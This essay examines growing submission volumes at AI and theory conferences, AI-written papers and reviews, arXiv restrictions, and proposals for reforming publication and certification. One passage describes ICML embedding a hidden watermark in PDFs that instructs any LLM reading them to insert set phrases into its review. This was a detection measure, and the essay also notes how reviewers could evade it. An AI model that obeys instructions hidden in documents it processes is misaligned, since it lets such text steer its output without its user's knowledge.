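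If a conference accepts a quarter of its submissions and gives each one four reviews, its reviewers write 16 reviews per accepted paper, whatever happens to the rejected ones afterwards. This holds even though real papers do not have equal chances. A strong paper may get in at once and a weak one may fail at ten conferences, and authors improve some papers between rounds, abandon others and send others to conferences that are easier to get into. At the same acceptance rate, the figure changes only if the average number of reviews per submission changes, for instance when the chairs reject some papers without review.

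The amount of reviewing that a higher acceptance rate would save depends much more on the assumptions. If authors keep resubmitting until they succeed, every paper eventually gets in, and a strict conference only delays it. Raising the rate from 25% to 50% would then halve the reviewing and let in the same papers.

If authors resubmit only half of their rejected papers, a paper goes through 1/(1 − (1 − *a*)/2) rounds on average, which is 1.6 rounds at an acceptance rate of 25% and 1.33 at 50%. The higher rate saves only a sixth of the reviewing, and it raises the share of papers that eventually appear from 40% to 67%. Whether conferences should accept more papers to spare reviewers therefore depends on how many rejected papers come back. Accepting more saves a lot of reviewing if most of them do, but if few do, it mainly means publishing work that its authors would have dropped.

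The calculation also assumes a steady flow of new papers. Resubmission increases the number of submissions, but at a constant acceptance rate, only a growing flow of new papers can keep that number rising year after year.

### Submissions in 2025 and 2026

ICML's submissions grew by an average of about 28% a year between 2015 and 2025, then doubled the following year. The ICML figures below for 2015 and 2025 come from the Wikipedia article, and those for 2026 from the conference's own fact sheet (ICML, 2026). ICLR's submission numbers are round figures from *Explaining the New Policies*, in which the program committee of STOC, a theory conference, described the growth it feared. ICLR's 2026 acceptance count comes from Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*. Their ICML figure is 200 lower than ICML's own, so their ICLR figure may be slightly off too.

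| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2015 | 1,037 | 270 | 26.0% |
| ICML 2025 | 12,107 | 3,260 | 26.9% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% |
| ICLR 2025 | about 12,000 | | |
| ICLR 2026 | about 20,000 | 5,355 | about 27% |
| ICLR 2027 | about 60,000 | | |

Hiemstra (2026) also gave the number for ICLR 2027 as 60,000 and cited Denny Zhou's observation that this was more than the total for 2013 to 2026. The description of Zhou's table gives 55,972 for 2026, but this must be the total for all those years, since STOC's committee put 2026 alone at about 20,000. Sokolov and Kogan reported 7,896 papers in the main track of NeurIPS 2026, which made it the largest of the three. The first NeurIPS, in 1987, had 90.

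ICML's acceptance rate was almost the same in 2026 as in 2015, although it ranged from 21% to 30% in the intervening years. The number of accepted papers grew along with submissions, which rose to 24 times their earlier number. Fortnow attributed selectivity to a shortage of slots, but a fixed number of slots would have made ICML far stricter over that period. The pattern seems to fit Grudin's account of one in four as a convenient cutoff better, though habit could also produce it.

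ICML had more than 17,000 reviewers for its 24,661 submissions in 2026. If each submission got four reviews, they wrote nearly 99,000, or about six each, and spent almost three-quarters of that effort on papers that ICML rejected. At the same rate per person, ICLR 2027 would need more than 40,000 reviewers for 60,000 submissions. If it had only 17,000 and each gave 20 hours, Barak's ratio would be fewer than six hours per paper, compared with about 14 for ICML's submissions.

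Reviewers are hard to find. ICML's integrity chairs, Su and Su, wrote in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that submissions to AI conferences had grown exponentially while the pool of good reviewers had grown much more slowly. NeurIPS (2026) received 477 proposals for workshops, the smaller meetings attached to the conference. To judge them, it invited 1,021 reviewers, mostly from its lists of the best reviewers of past years, and recruited 353.

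If ICLR accepts the same share of papers as in 2026, it will publish about 16,000, more than NeurIPS and ICML combined in 2026. If it accepts the same number instead, its acceptance rate will drop to 9%, and at four reviews per submission, reviewers will write about 45 reviews for each accepted paper. At that rate, authors who kept resubmitting would need 11 rounds on average to get a paper accepted.

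The meetings have also become very large. ICML's total attendance, including online participants, rose from more than 8,000 in 2025 to 22,789 in 2026. Of those, 20,456 came in person, and general registration sold out for the first time. NeurIPS expected about 35,000 people in December 2026, split between Sydney, Atlanta and Paris.

### AI-written papers

Computing conferences were growing quickly long before language models could write papers, so AI cannot explain the whole load. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reported that monthly submissions to the arXiv took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, but only two more to nearly double again, to 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris attributed the increase partly to advanced AI tools, and wrote that submissions per author were rising sharply at open repositories generally.

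The September papers also led to almost 9,000 support tickets for the arXiv's staff and moderators, many of whom are volunteers. Barak's view that posting minor results does no harm is therefore less convincing than it was in 2016. On 1 October the arXiv began limiting how often anyone could submit, as a stopgap. Lemire (2026), in *Research paper overload*, gave the limit as two papers a month.

Organizers have some evidence about who sends the extra papers. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for several computational linguistics conferences, received roughly 17,000 in May 2026. Its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) reports that 38% of them came from authors with no available publication record, and that some were outright spam. A surge of papers from newcomers is what one would expect if AI let people write plausible papers without years of training, though a missing record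 does not show that an AI wrote the paper, since new researchers have no record either.

Nihar Shah, one of TMLR's editors-in-chief, looked at authorship more directly by inviting authors from ten submissions to discuss their work. Most could not answer basic or technical questions about it, according to TMLR's September 2026 summary. Shah had chosen papers that the journal was already about to reject without review, so the result is weak evidence about the typical submission. It does show that some people submit papers they do not understand, which was much harder when they had to write the papers themselves.

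Bad papers are only part of the problem. STOC's committee worried that AI had made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or knowing why anyone had studied them. Conferences cannot simply filter such papers out as spam, and have to decide whether to accept a correct result that none of its authors can explain.

### AI-written reviews

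In 2026, ICML tested whether letting reviewers use large language models (LLMs) affected peer review. Some reviewers worked under a policy that banned LLMs and others under one that allowed limited help from them, and ICML randomized the assignment for a subset of papers and reviewers. Dudík (2026) found in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that the policy had almost no effect on decisions, scores or reviewers' confidence, though reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer.

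However, the comparison is between two policies, and many reviewers did not follow theirs. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents under the ban said they had used an LLM anyway, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted to at least one forbidden use. This makes the two groups more alike and would hide part of any effect of LLMs. The 1,486 respondents were fewer than a tenth of ICML's reviewers, and they may have been more or less honest than the rest. Even so, their answers show that the ban did not keep AI out of reviewing.

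ICML tried to enforce its rules on LLM use in reviews. According to an area chair's blog post, *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, the organizers put a machine-readable watermark in the PDFs that instructed any LLM reading the file to use particular phrases in its review. When those phrases turned up, a person checked the case, and ICML rejected the submissions of reviewers who had broken the rules, including one in the area chair's batch. This method catches reviewers who paste a whole PDF into a chatbot, but it would miss a reviewer who typed in a few paragraphs or noticed the phrases and deleted them.

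Several venues no longer rely on banning LLMs. In 2026, FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, prohibited authors from using LLMs to generate text. For 2027, it will allow generated content if authors disclose it and take full responsibility for it (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*). AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, added an official AI review, which authors were due to receive with the human reviews in November 2026 (AISTATS, *Call for Papers*). In July, TMLR began giving every submission one AI-generated review, which assesses only whether the work is sound.

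If these reviews are any good, Y now includes more than human hours, and Barak's ratio could improve even as submissions rise. The ICML experiment cannot settle this, because similar scores and decisions do not show whether LLMs saved reviewers time or helped them find errors.

### The STOC experiment

STOC's rules for 2027, which revived some of the critics' old proposals, are the most thorough attempt to keep a conference working as Barak described. The 99-member program committee adopted them by a vote after intense debate. The committee feared that a surge in submissions would prevent meaningful discussion, that people unfamiliar with the field's standards would submit mediocre papers, and that speakers would be unable to answer basic questions about their own results.

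To control volume, the committee limits each author to five submissions. Naming authors makes them accountable for their work and makes it easier for the committee to find reviewers without conflicts of interest. Public submission discourages rushed drafts and removes the confidentiality risk of giving a manuscript to an LLM, so committee members and outside reviewers may use LLMs if the authors consent. The committee expects them to evaluate the work themselves and to say how they used AI.

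STOC's submission rules do not fit perfectly with the arXiv's. Its call for papers required every paper to be submitted to the arXiv before the 2 November deadline, one month after the arXiv began limiting how many papers each person could submit. A theorist who left five papers until October would have needed coauthors to submit some of them.

The video requirement applies Barak's preference for talks to the selection process. At least one author must appear on screen and explain the problem, the main results and the ideas behind the proofs. Authors may use AI to make the slides but not to give the presentation. According to STOC's instructions, reviewers do not have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

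This rule is defensible for a meeting but strange for a record of results. If a conference is meant to help researchers learn from each other, a speaker who cannot explain the work is of little use. But a correct proof of an important theorem is still correct if its author explains it badly. As the committee noted, theory conferences both select the top papers and bring people together, and AI has made these purposes more likely to conflict. Until recently, someone who had proved a major theorem could nearly always explain it.

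Watching the videos would also take a lot of time. STOC's public list of submissions has 1,665 papers. At 20 to 30 minutes each, the videos would run for 555 to 833 hours. Even if only one committee member handled each submission, every member would have about 17 papers to read and six to eight hours of video to watch.

The committee wrote that "STOC'25 and STOC'26 had ~800 submissions," which almost certainly means 800 each, not 800 together. It said it was reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 submissions in 2027, citing increases of 50% and 66% at two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS. Increasing 800 by 50% gives 1,200, and doubling it gives 1,600. If the two editions had shared 800 submissions, the committee would have been predicting that the number would at least triple, with no evidence from theory conferences for growth that large.

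Submissions to STOC about doubled and slightly exceeded the top of the forecast, despite the limit per author and the extra work of making a video. The numbering on the list has gaps, so the committee may have received more papers that were later withdrawn. The committee had warned that without the new policies it might receive many more than 1,600. Nobody knows how many papers the rules deterred, but they did not return STOC to the size at which its old process worked.

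### Calls for a different model

Two position papers in 2025 had already called the AI conference system unsustainable. In *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025) reported that the average author was publishing over 4.5 papers a year, more than double the rate a decade earlier, and that attendance at meetings such as NeurIPS 2024 was beginning to exceed venue capacity. ICML's registration sold out in 2026, which supports their point about venues. Some of their other evidence is weaker. They found that 71% of the online discussion they examined was negative and that 35% mentioned mental health, but people with complaints are more likely to post. They also noted that one conference emits more carbon than its host city does in a day, but this does not show whether the meeting is worth holding.

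Chen and colleagues proposed separating reviewing, presentation and networking, and letting local organizers run parts of the system under global coordination. NeurIPS moved partway toward this in 2026 by meeting in three cities. Regional meetings shorten journeys and reduce crowding, but they lighten reviewers' workload only if fewer papers are submitted or more people review them.

*The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) proposed that authors assess the reviews they receive, with some protection against unprofessional reviewers, and that conferences systematically reward people for reviewing. It proposed little regulation of authors because this would be difficult in practice, but organizers were regulating authors a year later.

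### What organizers have tried

CVPR, the main conference on computer vision, allows each author 25 submissions. ACL Rolling Review allows 20 per cycle, with at most five as first author. Even STOC's limit of five affects only unusually productive people. Such a limit can't do much about newcomers who submit a single paper, and ACL Rolling Review found that among the May submissions that added no reviewer to the pool, most authors had submitted only one paper.

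Since October 2026, ACL Rolling Review has therefore required authors to name, for each submission, a qualified person who will review or chair in that cycle and who vouches that the paper is ready for a top conference. One person can support at most two submissions and may have to write up to ten reviews. The service reviews other submissions only if it has capacity left, and chooses among them by lottery. In Barak's terms, the policy makes Y grow with X. It is the only one of these remedies that would still work if submissions tripled again, provided that the people named do the work properly. A reviewer who serves only to get a colleague's paper considered has little reason to be thorough and a temptation to let an LLM write the reviews.

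The policy is hard on beginners, who may not know anyone qualified to review. ACL Rolling Review was asked to allow newcomers one submission exempt from the policy, but answered that the data suggested it could not. It has broadened the qualifications for reviewers, lets authors nominate someone who did not work on the paper, and plans to match newcomers with mentors. CVPR is somewhat more lenient. For 2027, it lets each author submit at most one paper on which nobody has the publication record to serve as a reviewer.

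Other organizers are trying to improve papers before reviewers see them. In September 2026, Google gave ICLR authors a week's access to its Paper Assistant Tool, which comments privately on a draft. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026) reported in *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* that 94% of participants in an earlier trial at STOC had found the feedback helpful. At ICML, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said the tool had found significant gaps that took them more than an hour to fix, and 31% of those with experimental results had run new experiments because of it. These figures may overstate the tool's usefulness, since the chairs announced the program together with Google and authors who disliked the tool may not have answered. If they are roughly right, many submissions contain problems that a machine can find. Fixing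 those problems saves reviewers some work on each paper, but making papers easier to finish may also lead to more submissions.

ICML also asked authors to rank their own submissions to deal with noisy review scores. The rankings add information without requiring more reviews, but only for authors who submit several papers.

Hiemstra, who called it "completely insane" to use AI for reviewing, went much further and suggested that conferences might only invite speakers, while all the papers go online. That would end the reviewing load at conferences, but like Fortnow's plan, it would leave researchers needing another way to show that their work is good.

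### Would journals have the same load?

Barak's arithmetic implies that papers would overwhelm journals too, and steps that journals took in 2026 suggest he was right. TMLR has no deadlines to rush authors, yet its submissions grew so quickly that in June 2026 it announced annual quotas for authors. Its editors announced in *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) that from January 2027 they would expect projects to be much more ambitious than a year or two earlier. They will treat work as a class project if someone could produce it with a few generic prompts to an AI agent. For some submissions, an automated system will also interview the authors, who must take part to get a full review.

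Political scientists publish mainly in journals, and they face the same pressure. The *American Journal of Political Science* (AJPS, 2026) introduced a cap on submissions in November, and its editors opened the announcement by listing the parts of writing a paper that AI now helps with, from reviewing the literature to designing a statistical model. So the pressure does not come only from conference deadlines or the customs of computer science.

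Some conferences let journals do the reviewing for part of their program. NeurIPS (2026) gave 88 papers from TMLR and two other journals a place at its December meeting, about 1% as many as were in its main track. Moving many more papers this way would help only if the journals could find referees, and they would have to ask largely the same people who already review for NeurIPS. A new journal in any small field whose researchers also publish at the big conferences would have the same problem.

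A journal editor can let papers wait until a good referee is free, whereas a conference has to decide in time for its meeting. If ICLR runs short of reviewers for its 60,000 papers, it must reject some unread, accept worse reviews or use automated review. A journal's reviews need not get worse as submissions rise, but its queue gets longer, so authors who need a decision before they apply for jobs will still prefer a conference.

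## The case for separating distribution from certification

A slow journal does less harm if everyone can already read the paper. Fortnow and Vardi saw online archives as a quick way to spread results, but their main aim was to restore journals. Other reformers built their proposals around archives. They wanted researchers to post every paper as soon as it was finished and to let journals, committees or other groups certify it later, perhaps several times. Machine learning researchers have almost completely adopted early posting, but separate certification has had much less success.

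### What the arXiv checks

Physicists used to mail paper copies of unreviewed manuscripts to libraries at laboratories and universities around the world, according to Scientific American. The arXiv, founded in 1991, moved this exchange online. Its computing section, formally the Computing Research Repository (CoRR), began in 1998 as a partnership with the ACM and a digital library of technical reports, according to the section's home page, *Computer Science archive*. The arXiv left Cornell University in July 2026 and is now an independent nonprofit.

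Volunteer moderators check that each submission is in the right subject area and is likely to interest professional researchers before it becomes public. If it looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and the paper appears. The arXiv's guide for *Volunteer Moderators* describes a typical day's work as about 10 papers in 10 minutes, and states that moderators are not referees. A moderator can't check a proof in a minute, but can notice that a paper belongs in another category or is something the arXiv typically refuses under its *Policies for specific content types*, such as a course project, an opinion piece or a proposal for future research.

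At that pace, looking once at each of the 40,363 papers submitted in September 2026 would take about 670 hours, or a few hours for each of several hundred volunteers. The overload therefore probably comes from papers that need more than a look. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time (quoted in Gault, 2026). As a result, other authors' papers can wait days or weeks.

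AI researchers came to depend on the arXiv within a few years. *Evolving Methods for Evaluating and Disseminating Computing Research* (Zorn, Conte and colleagues, 2020) reported that the number of AI papers appearing there rose from roughly 500 in 2010 to 13,000 in 2017. KDnuggets' *The ICLR Experiment* (2016) noted that some deep learning papers had started subfields before any venue published them. According to *Rise of the Community Champions* (2025), the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun has said that, of his papers that no venue ever accepted, the most cited is only on the arXiv.

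A commentator quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* suggested that arXiv is arguably displacing journals and conferences in AI, so that having a complete paper there can itself confer status. If so, distribution and certification are not really separate, because readers are treating arXiv's one-minute check as a sign of quality.

### Halpern and Parkes

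*Journals For Certification, Conferences For Rapid Dissemination* (2011), by Joseph Halpern and David Parkes, proposed a division of labor between journals and conferences. Halpern ran the public archive CoRR and had been editor-in-chief of the *Journal of the ACM*. Under the proposal, researchers would post all papers on a public archive such as CoRR. Certification would then matter more, because each paper would need a way to stand out from the rest. Journals would do most of the certifying, because they can work without deadlines or strict page limits, check results over several rounds, and issue a credential that other sciences recognize. Conferences would continue to spread results and bring people together.

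Halpern and Parkes used "journal" to mean only an editor-in-chief and a board whom the community recognizes as a certifying authority. Such a journal needs no publisher and, if the archive holds the paper, no distribution of its own. It also has no reason to require exclusivity. An author working between computing and economics could write a version for each community and get each certified by the appropriate journal, or even seek two certifications for the same paper. Archival venues don't allow a second certification of the same paper, because they treat a certified paper as already published.

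They considered citation counts as a substitute for journals and rejected them. Fields cite at different rates, and fads influence the counts, which also vary by database. An economist also cannot learn from a citation count that a computer science paper is relevant to economics, or that its results are correct. This seems right, since people can cite a theorem for years without checking the proof.

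The plan depended on journals becoming much faster. Halpern and Parkes suggested limiting the length of papers that need a quick decision and using the same reviewer for the conference and journal versions. A journal that rejected a paper could also pass its reviews on to the next journal, as Halpern had done at the *Journal of the ACM* when authors asked. Their most concrete example was *The B.E. Journal of Theoretical Economics*, where authors either paid $350 per submission or promised to review two papers within 21 days each, with a $200 penalty for lateness. ACL Rolling Review's 2026 policy of asking authors to supply a reviewer follows the same principle but doesn't involve money.

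Advocates of separating distribution from certification expected reviewers to have more time for journals once conferences mattered less. But researchers will not stop relying on conferences for certification until journals are fast, and the reviewers who could make journals fast are busy with conference papers.

### VLDB and SIGGRAPH

Database researchers got around this problem by having the same reviewers serve a journal and a conference. Authors who want to present a paper at the VLDB conference have to submit it to a journal, the *Proceedings of the VLDB Endowment* (PVLDB). In 2011, as Halpern and Parkes described it, authors could submit at any time of year, and the journal guaranteed reviews within two months. Reviewers could ask for a revision and see the new version, and an editor checked the final text. If PVLDB accepted the paper by a given date, the authors could present it at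 the next VLDB. Strict page limits remained, but authors could publish an extended version in another journal.

Computer graphics links its main conference, SIGGRAPH, to the journal *ACM Transactions on Graphics* in two ways. Authors can submit to the conference, which accepts papers conditionally. One of the original reviewers then checks that the authors have made the requested changes, and the journal publishes the paper in an issue that replaces the proceedings. Authors can also submit directly to the journal at any time, under looser page limits, and may present the published article at SIGGRAPH.

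The first SIGGRAPH route changes the least. It keeps the conference's deadline and length limits, which, as Halpern and Parkes pointed out, make serious revision difficult. Its main benefit is giving authors a journal article to show a tenure committee. PVLDB and the second SIGGRAPH route let authors take the time a paper needs. They also send a revised paper back to reviewers who already know it, which avoids much of the repeated reading that follows a rejection.

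These arrangements separate certification from presentation, so a paper can pass review months before anyone gives a talk about it, but the journal still both certifies and publishes. None requires an archive, but an author using any of them could post the paper to arXiv on the day of submission.

ECML/PKDD (2012), a European machine learning conference, borrowed the idea and proposed a track similar to VLDB's that would involve two journals. It left its existing reviewing procedures unchanged to keep the experiment safe. According to Zorn and colleagues, rolling deadlines and multiple deadlines per year had become widely used in computing by 2020, and VLDB was one of the first to adopt them.

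### Wallach's CSPub

Dan Wallach, a computer scientist at Rice University, first posted *Rebooting the CS Publication Process* in June 2010. He proposed replacing the publishing infrastructure with a system he called CSPub, which would combine an archive like the arXiv, software for managing conference submissions, and a search engine that counts citations. Authors would submit to a conference by posting the paper publicly and flagging it for that conference. A journal would be "nothing more than an organization that adds metadata notations to papers," so anyone could start one for almost nothing. A respected professor's list of the best papers on a topic would work as a small journal.

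Wallach expected CSPub to reduce resubmission. A rejected paper would already have a priority date and could be collecting citations. Its authors could wait to see whether anyone used it, then improve and resubmit it or give up. CSPub would also store the rejecting committee's reviews, and the authors could show these to the next committee and explain what they had changed. An anonymous reviewer of the proposal wanted to tag rejected papers permanently in public, which Wallach thought many researchers would find offensive.

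The arXiv has since provided a partial test. When Wallach wrote, Halpern expected CoRR to receive just over 7,000 new papers in all of 2011. The arXiv's list of computer science *Authors and titles for December 2025* has 12,036 entries, including papers cross-listed from other fields. Machine learning authors now establish priority and reach readers immediately, yet they still routinely resubmit rejected papers, probably because they need the acceptance itself. A student looking for a job cannot wait several years for citations to serve the same purpose.

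Nobody built CSPub as a whole. Wallach had identified the main obstacle as the income that the ACM, the IEEE and other societies would lose from subscriptions and digital libraries. He hoped that one organization would start with a single conference and require its authors to use the system.

### LeCun's reviewing entities

In *A New Publishing Model in Computer Science*, LeCun proposed what he called a stock exchange for papers. Authors post their work on an open repository. Any "reviewing entity" may then review it, whether or not the authors want it to. An entity can be a journal board, a conference committee, an informal group or one person. Authors may also request a review from one entity at a time, which has about two weeks to accept or refuse the request. The entities publish their reviews as citable documents, signed or unsigned, and readers rate them. Several entities can endorse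 the same paper. Entities have a reason to look for good papers, because they gain reputation by being the first to rate highly a paper that later proves important.

LeCun's main example of the damage selective conferences do was SIFT, David Lowe's method for recognizing objects in images. Two leading computer vision conferences rejected early versions in about 1997 and 1998, and one of them accepted a later version in 1999, but only as a poster. The journal article came out in 2004 and became the most cited paper in the engineering sciences in 2005. LeCun believed the delay held back computer vision by several years.

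The case is weaker than it looks. Anyone could read about Lowe's SIFT method in the 1999 proceedings, and by LeCun's own account researchers accepted it only after Lowe demonstrated a working real-time system. An archive would have made the early versions available a year or two sooner, but Lowe would still have had to convince other researchers.

### ICLR

LeCun presented his proposal in a debate at NIPS, as NeurIPS was then called. *Future Publication Models @ NIPS*, a blog post on the debate, describes several less radical plans that also came up. Zoubin Ghahramani's *A modest proposal* suggested a journal with four deadlines a year and a standing college of about 300 reviewers. Papers accepted by the journal would make up most of an annual conference. The blog post itself suggests that NIPS could reach something like LeCun's system in four years by changing one thing a year. NIPS would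 first require authors to post on the arXiv, then open a journal alongside the conference, then publish reviews, and finally let different groups add their own approvals.

LeCun and Yoshua Bengio instead tried some of these ideas at a new conference, ICLR. They created it in 2012, as KDnuggets reported, and it first met in 2013. Authors posted their papers on the arXiv and submitted them through OpenReview, a website that Andrew McCallum's group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst developed. Anyone could read the anonymous reviews there and add comments.

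ICLR adopted early posting and public reviews, but not the market. It has a deadline, appoints its own reviewers and makes one decision on each paper, so it certifies work in much the same way as NeurIPS. In 2018 it also began hiding authors' names from reviewers, a practice LeCun had criticized. ICLR began as an attempt to escape selective conferences, but its acceptance rate is now almost the same as ICML's. It did add a public record, so readers can see why a committee rejected a paper and judge whether the decision was right.

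### Bengio's proposal

By 2020 Bengio was on ICLR's board and the advisory board of NeurIPS, and had helped organize both conferences for years. In *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning*, he wrote that discussions about improving the conferences usually led only to small changes. His research group faced a deadline about every two months, and students sometimes came to him two months before one to ask what they could finish in time. Authors sent rejected papers to the next conference for "a new sample of reviewers." Because decisions were noisy, many of these papers eventually got in, but only after taking up a lot of reviewers' time.

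Under his plan, authors would first submit to a journal that reviewed papers quickly. Each conference's program committee would then pick the papers it liked best from those the journal had accepted and scored. A committee could choose a paper from a year or two earlier that was only now attracting interest, since the arXiv already spread results quickly.

This would address the waste Bengio described, because one set of reviews could serve every conference. His argument about deadlines is less certain. He thought authors would polish their papers for longer because they would not know exactly when the journal would accept them and so could not aim at a particular conference. But that uncertainty could also make them submit earlier. A student who needs an acceptance by December and cannot predict how long review will take has good reason to submit in the spring, even if the paper isn't ready.

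NeurIPS has adopted only a small part of the plan, by giving a few papers from TMLR and two other journals a place at its meeting.

### Reviews that nobody requests

Halpern and Parkes knew of no successful system in which people attach reviews to papers. The experts whose opinions readers most want are busy, and volunteers would review a rather odd selection of papers. LeCun's earlier proposal was more hopeful. He expected any paper that attracted attention to get a proper review, because researchers with rival methods would want to point out its flaws. Ratings would also give reviewers something to put on their CVs.

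An example in Zorn and colleagues supports LeCun to some extent. In 2020 a preprint on bioRxiv, an archive for biology, wrongly identified COVID-19 as human-made. Other researchers found the error within hours, and the paper was gone the next day. Zorn and colleagues warned that this was only an anecdote, and it concerned a subject that people worldwide were following. Few researchers are eager to refute a sound but unexciting paper on a small topic, so someone has to ask an expert to read it. This is a good argument for keeping editors, which favors Halpern and Parkes's version of the plan over LeCun's.

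### Famous and unknown authors

At the NIPS debate, Hanna Wallach argued that hiding authors' names from reviewers is particularly important for people who are unknown or work at unknown institutions. Authors lose much of this protection if they post a paper under their names before it is reviewed. LeCun called this "clearly the main issue" with his proposal. He answered that anonymous review is biased too, because reviewers recognize non-native English and prefer papers that cite their own work. He argued that published reviews would make blatant unfairness visible, and conceded that readers might ignore papers by unknown authors, "but at least they will be published."

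Publishing reviews can expose unfair ones, but it doesn't help an author whose paper nobody reviews. That author may be worse off than at a conference, which has to assign reviewers to every paper it considers. LeCun argues more convincingly that a dated public paper lets an unknown author prove who had the idea first, which is hard to do with a rejected manuscript.

Another participant, in a comment on *Future Publication Models @ NIPS*, worried about doctoral students, who need to get early work reviewed without having the reviews attached to their names for the rest of their careers. Yee Whye Teh suggested a compromise: hiding authors' names from reviewers at least during the initial review. NeurIPS and ICLR now do this but let authors post preprints under their names, so the protection depends on reviewers not looking the paper up.

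### Journals that refuse proceedings papers

Computational biologists had a different problem with conference publishing, because some leading biology journals would not accept work that had already appeared at RECOMB or ISMB, two of the field's main conferences. Halpern and Parkes described how the ACM's conference on electronic commerce dealt with the same problem. It reviewed full papers but allowed authors to publish just a one-page abstract in the proceedings, so they could still submit the full paper to a journal. Few other conferences offered this option.

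An archive helps these authors only if the journal they want does not count a preprint as prior publication. Many publishers have relaxed this rule, and Wallach noted that Elsevier was already letting authors post preprints of accepted papers. But a biology journal that refuses proceedings papers will still refuse one that is also on the arXiv. To publish in such a journal, these authors need the conference to stop publishing the full text or the journal to change its rules.

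### The arXiv's 2025 rule

LeCun thought the main way his system could fail was "a deluge of terrible papers." He considered this unlikely because posting a paper would not by itself count on a CV, and readers would ignore the bad ones. Readers can ignore bad papers, but moderators have to look at every submission, and AI has since made papers much easier to write.

On 31 October 2025, the arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* that its computing section would consider review articles (surveys) and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. Conference workshop review does not count. 404 Media reported that the section was receiving hundreds of surveys a month, and the arXiv complained of papers that were "little more than annotated bibliographies." The arXiv presented the change as stricter enforcement of an old rule. Moderators had previously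 accepted some of these papers if they were of scholarly interest and came from researchers the moderators knew.

The arXiv added further restrictions in 2026. Since January, new authors have needed an endorsement from an established author because an academic email address is no longer enough, Gault reported. Authors who submit unchecked LLM output, such as references to nonexistent papers, risk a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026). The October limit allows two papers a month and no more than three active submissions at a time. It applies to the person who submits, so telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blogger, expected large collaborations to avoid it by taking turns submitting.

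The arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of the limit, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was about 4% more than in September, compared with average monthly growth of just under 3% over the previous two years. The number might have risen further without the limit, but most of the growth evidently doesn't come from a few people submitting dozens of papers.

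Avasthi (2026) objected that the arXiv was turning into a journal by accident. With the limit in place, the amount of research that enters the record each month depends on how much time volunteer moderators have, rather than on how much research people do. That is fair, but an archive that screens papers has always needed enough people to screen them. Boboris explained that moderators rarely had to limit submissions in the past because people could only write papers so fast. Dietterich's complaint about delays also shows that accepting everything would slow distribution for careful authors, unless the arXiv gave up moderation.

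The 2025 rule departs more seriously from the archive-first plan than the monthly limit does. A capped author can post a third paper next month, but a survey author must have the paper accepted by a journal or conference before arXiv will consider it. For these papers, certification now comes before distribution. The rule saves moderators' time by passing work to peer reviewers, who are also scarce and need hours for each paper. It also delays surveys, which go out of date quickly in a fast-moving field.

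Authors can still post such papers elsewhere. The Stanford Digital Repository offered to host them for Stanford researchers and give them a DOI, a permanent identifier that others can cite. But a university repository does not have the arXiv's daily readership, and researchers outside Stanford need to find another repository.

The rule also makes the lack of a journal a bigger problem for a research area. Its researchers can keep posting experiments and proofs on the arXiv, but before they can post a survey of the area or an argument about its direction, they have to get it accepted by a general journal or conference, whose reviewers may know little about the subject. Alignment researchers were in this position for almost a year, until the Alignment Journal opened in October 2026.

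## How reliable conference selection is

An acceptance is good evidence about a paper only if a second, equally qualified committee would probably have accepted it too. NeurIPS has tested this twice by having two committees judge the same papers. Both times, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

### The 2014 experiment

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the program chairs in 2014, picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two committees. They divided the reviewers at random and the area chairs by hand, so that both committees covered the same range of expertise. Authors answered each set of reviews separately, and the conference accepted a paper if either committee did. The reviewers did not know which papers were duplicates, though the area chairs did.

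*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that, of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. The first committee alone accepted 21 and the second alone accepted 22, so they disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%.

The first committee accepted 43 papers and the second 44. If each had picked that many at random, they would have agreed on about 11 acceptances (43 × 44 / 166) and disagreed on 64 of the 166 papers (39%). The real committees agreed on twice as many acceptances and disagreed on a third fewer papers.

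The 26% disagreement rate is low partly because both committees rejected most papers. At a conference that accepts 5% of submissions, two committees choosing at random would agree on more than 90% of them. Someone reading a CV needs to know how many accepted papers would be accepted again. In this experiment, each committee accepted about half of the papers the other had accepted, whereas a committee choosing at random would have accepted about a quarter. The estimate is rough because there were so few acceptances, and Cortes and Lawrence put the true share between 38% and 64%.

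### Why Barak and Vardi give different figures

Barak wrote that the committees agreed on 50% of accepted papers, while Vardi wrote that each rejected close to 60% of the other's. Barak's figure is right. The higher figure comes from *the nips experiment* (Price, 2014), a blog post written just after the conference. Price worked from the 43 disagreements and the committees' target acceptance rate of 22.5%, which is 37 or 38 of the 166 papers. Splitting the disagreements evenly means each committee accepted 21.5 papers that the other rejected, or about 57% of its acceptances. But the committees actually accepted 43 or 44 papers each, which lowers the share to 49%. Vardi's 60% also doesn't fit the 25% acceptance rate he gave, since that rate means about 42 acceptances and a share of 51%.

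Price suggested as a rule of thumb that committees reliably reject half of all submissions and toss a coin for each of the rest. Under this rule, 12.5% of papers would be accepted by both committees, 25% by only one, and 62.5% by neither. Out of 166 papers, that is about 21, 42 and 104, close to the actual counts of 22, 43 and 101.

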